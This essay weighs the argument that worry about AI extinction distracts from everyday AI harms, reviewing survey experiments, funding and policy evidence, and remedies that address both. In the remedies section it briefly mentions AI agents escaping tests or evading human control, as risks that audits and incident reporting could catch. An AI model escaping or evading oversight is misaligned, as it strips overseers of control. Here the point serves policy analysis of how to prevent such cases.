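Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, defend the argument by saying that governments pass only so many laws a year and that academics cannot study every danger at once. They add that people take cues from each other on what to worry about, so a dramatic topic can crowd out others. They conclude that making extinction a global priority would necessarily divert effort from problems such as privacy and AI's effects on workers. They don't want research on extinction to stop, but they think extinction is too unlikely to rank alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

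In *AI and the falling sky*, Jecker, Atuire and colleagues (2024) are more concerned with who sets the agenda. AI companies profit from their products, so they have a conflict of interest when they lead the debate about which dangers matter. A 2019 review of 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines found none from Africa or South America. If the people most exposed to a harm have no say in setting priorities, others may overlook it without deciding that it is unimportant. This makes the second premise more believable, because harms can be neglected without anyone distracting the public on purpose. Jecker and colleagues also recommend a "wide-angle lens" that takes extinction seriously alongside present harms.

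The first premise is true, but we can't infer from it where the money would otherwise have gone. Coefficient Giving works on about a dozen causes and grew partly out of GiveWell, the charity evaluator. If it stopped funding AI safety, it might spend the money on malaria nets, which wouldn't help victims of deepfakes. Concern with AI catastrophe would still be diverting money from people in poverty, and Jecker and colleagues quote the philosopher Amia Srinivasan making this complaint. But that complaint is about poverty, not everyday harms from AI.

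The mathematician Olle Häggström questions whether concern with catastrophe causes the neglect of everyday harms. In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (2024), he considers whether total attention to AI risks is fixed or can grow. Suppose £100 million goes to these risks, with £20 million for catastrophes and £80 million for everyday harms. If the total is fixed, raising spending on catastrophes to £50 million cuts spending on everyday harms to £50 million. But if warnings about catastrophe persuade people that AI in general needs more scrutiny, the total might rise to £150 million, leaving £100 million for everyday harms. He thinks only evidence can settle which of these happens.

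Swoboda and colleagues examine whether talk of extinction distracts from everyday harms by attracting investment in AI, letting technology executives dominate policy debates, helping companies steer discussion towards the future, or prompting politicians to write laws for systems that don't exist yet. They find little evidence that it has done any of these. ChatGPT explains the rise in investment better, for instance, and executives in other industries, such as tobacco, have usually played down the dangers of their products. Exaggerating the danger to avoid regulation might well lead to more regulation.

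This is a good reply to the claim that companies invented the fear of extinction to protect themselves. Brauner and Chan, in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, add that most signatories of a well-known 2023 statement on extinction were academics who did not work for industry. But people outside industry have interests too. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extinction risk, and Brauner and Chan helped write the statement and collect signatures.

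Swoboda and colleagues are less convincing when they argue that attention to everyday harms has not fallen. To test the second premise, we have to compare what happened with what would have happened if nobody had talked about extinction. Suppose funding for everyday harms rose from £10 million to £15 million a year but would have risen to £20 million without that talk. Concern with extinction would then have reduced the funding by £5 million a year, even though the total grew.

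### The Hoes and Gilardi experiments

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) made that comparison for public opinion in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, using three online experiments with 10,800 people in total. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 people from the United Kingdom. The third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

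One group of participants read five headlines, each with a short lead text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another group read about immediate risks, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in topic but not in style.

Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. The first experiment asked how capable AI was of causing each outcome. Hoes and Gilardi worried that this question mixed up likelihood and impact, so the second asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant it would be. The third experiment asked all three questions.

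The existential headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing an existential catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Their effect on ratings of immediate harms was less consistent.

| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | Under 0.01 |
| Capability | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
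| Capability | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A low p-value means that chance alone would seldom produce a difference this large, and researchers usually look for a value below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted their p-values because they had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with so many tests a few would probably look significant by luck.

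Six of the seven changes are increases, the opposite of what the distraction argument predicts. The exception, a fall of 0.42 points in the second experiment, narrowly missed statistical significance and did not recur in the larger third experiment. The third experiment's figures imply that the true effect on impact was probably between −0.2 and +0.4 points. So the headlines may have distracted people slightly, but they probably did not distract them much.

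In the third experiment, people also rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them, whatever they had read. They rated the impact of the two about equally, which is surprising because existential harms include human extinction. But a ten-point scale can't record that someone thinks one outcome is a million times worse than another, so these ratings reflect what worries people but don't measure how large they think the harms are.

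The experiments leave much of the distraction argument untested. Five headlines are little exposure compared with years of news coverage. A person can also rate two dangers nine out of ten, but a foundation that spends money on one has less left for the other. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes says only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly treats the results as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open its effect on funding, expertise and regulation.

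### What institutions did

Most of the evidence about institutions comes from 2023, when the release of GPT-4 and two open letters made AI extinction a major news story. Five kinds of evidence are relevant:

- Politicians kept working on everyday harms. Besides Biden's order, members of Congress introduced bills on deepfakes, privacy and workers' rights. However, three of the four sessions on risk at the UK's AI Safety Summit dealt with subjects related to extinction.
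- Google searches for "algorithmic bias" and "AI ethics" increased. A simple statistical model suggests that interest in extinction slightly reduced searches for "AI ethics" and moderately reduced those for copyright, but had no clear effect on most related searches.
- Prominent critics of everyday harms gained followers on Twitter at least as fast as before.
- Foundations kept paying for this work. In August 2023, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years. Its grant in 2021 had been $570,000 over five years.
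- In environmental policy, rich countries have reduced air pollution while paying more attention to climate change. But they might have reduced it faster if they had worried less about the climate.

Häggström thinks this kind of evidence suggests that work on everyday harms gained substantially, but he warns that too much else changed at the same time to draw firm conclusions about causes. ChatGPT raised interest in everything to do with AI, which could have hidden some distraction from everyday harms. The evidence also covers only a few months, which is often how long foundations take to approve a grant. The $500 million from Humanity AI came two years later, so fear of extinction did not stop foundations from funding everyday concerns, though they might have given more without that fear.

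*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* quotes the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, a prominent critic who now says he was wrong to think that concern with catastrophe distracts from everyday harms. He thinks events have not confirmed such an effect on either individual opinions or the coalitions that influence policy. In his view, the two camps have often benefited from each other's work despite being unwilling to cooperate.

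Attention to everyday harms could also distract from catastrophic risks. The same post claims that hostility to AI ethics has made some American politicians dislike the word "safety", which makes it harder to interest them in catastrophic risks. A commenter adds that people who treat a short-term problem as the real problem with AI may draw money and talent away from preventing a catastrophe. These effects are no better proven than the critics' claim that fear of extinction distracts from everyday harms.

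On this evidence, philanthropists probably give too little to work on everyday AI harms, but there isn't much reason to think concern about catastrophe is the main cause. Even if it were, that would not settle whether work on everyday harms or on catastrophic risk deserves the money. Häggström points out that if the risk of extinction is real, work on it is essential, and if it is a fantasy, there is a strong case for spending the money elsewhere. The distraction argument therefore doesn't remove the need to estimate how much good each kind of work would do.

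### Remedies that serve both aims

A funder doesn't have to rank the two kinds of harm if one remedy would reduce both. Brauner and Chan argue that many such remedies exist because the harms share causes. One is that nobody knows how to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. A healthcare algorithm meant to give care to the patients who needed it most used past spending as a measure of need. Hospitals had historically spent less on Black patients, so the algorithm discriminated against them. A much more capable system that pursued the wrong measure could do far more damage.

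Competition is another shared cause, because it rewards companies and governments for using AI before checking it properly. To save effort, the Dutch tax authority adopted risk profiles made with AI, then wrongly accused tens of thousands of families of fraud and pushed them into poverty. Brauner and Chan therefore recommend independent audits, human oversight of critical decisions, and public control over the supply of computing power and data.

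Everyday harms and catastrophic risk may also overlap, because present harms can make a catastrophe more likely, as *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) and Kasirzadeh both argue.

Other remedies help with only one kind of harm, and some help with one while hindering the other.

| Remedy | Effect on everyday harms | Effect on catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Shows which failures are common and whom they hurt | May reveal near misses, such as agents escaping from a test |
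| Independent audits | Can find bias before people rely on a system | Could find systems that evade human control |
| Liability | Compensates victims and rewards care | Weaker, since no company could pay for a catastrophe |
| Removing bias from training data | Reduces discrimination | Probably very little |
| Limits on releasing models openly | May hinder transparency and help monopolies | Could stop dangerous models from spreading |
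| Helplines for deepfake victims | Help victims directly | None |

Richards and colleagues suggest that rules meant to prevent extinction, such as limits on open release, might get in the way of other aims. Swoboda and colleagues concede that such trade-offs may exist, and give cleaning training data as their example. In these cases a lawmaker has to decide which harm matters more, even if money is plentiful.

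Shared remedies can also obscure the need to set priorities. A law might let a regulator audit AI companies for any kind of danger, but checking a recruitment tool for bias takes different skills from testing whether an agent can escape its controls. A regulator with ten auditors would still have to decide how many should do each job. Incident reporting is easier to share, because one database can hold reports of wrongly refused benefits and escaped agents, though somebody has to decide which to investigate first.

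A shared remedy may also be less effective against each harm than a specialised one. Suppose a sum of money could pay for any of these:

- a general audit scheme that prevents 60 units of everyday harm and 60 of catastrophic harm
- a specialised scheme that prevents 90 units of everyday harm
- a specialised scheme that prevents 90 units of catastrophic harm

If a unit of everyday harm and a unit of catastrophic harm count equally, the general scheme is best, because it prevents 120 units. It remains best as long as catastrophic harm counts for between half and twice as much as everyday harm, so people who disagree about the ranking within those limits can agree on what to fund. Someone who thinks catastrophic harm counts three times as much should choose the third scheme, which is then worth 270 units, compared with 240 for the general scheme.

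Shared remedies may also be easier to pass into law. The Centre for Future Generations' *From catastrophic to concrete* tested messages about AI on 1,063 people and found that risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, while existential risk had the least in every demographic group. The centre concludes that campaigns about everyday concerns could create demand for rules that also reduce larger risks. But a campaign about children might produce only rules about children, so anyone relying on it to reduce catastrophic risk would need to check that the proposed rules do that too.

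Last, Brauner and Chan propose that AI companies spend less on making their systems smarter and more on making them safer and studying their effects on society. This could pay for more of both kinds of work without taking money from either. But a foundation with £1 million left to spend would still have to choose between a helpline for deepfake victims and research on containing AI agents.
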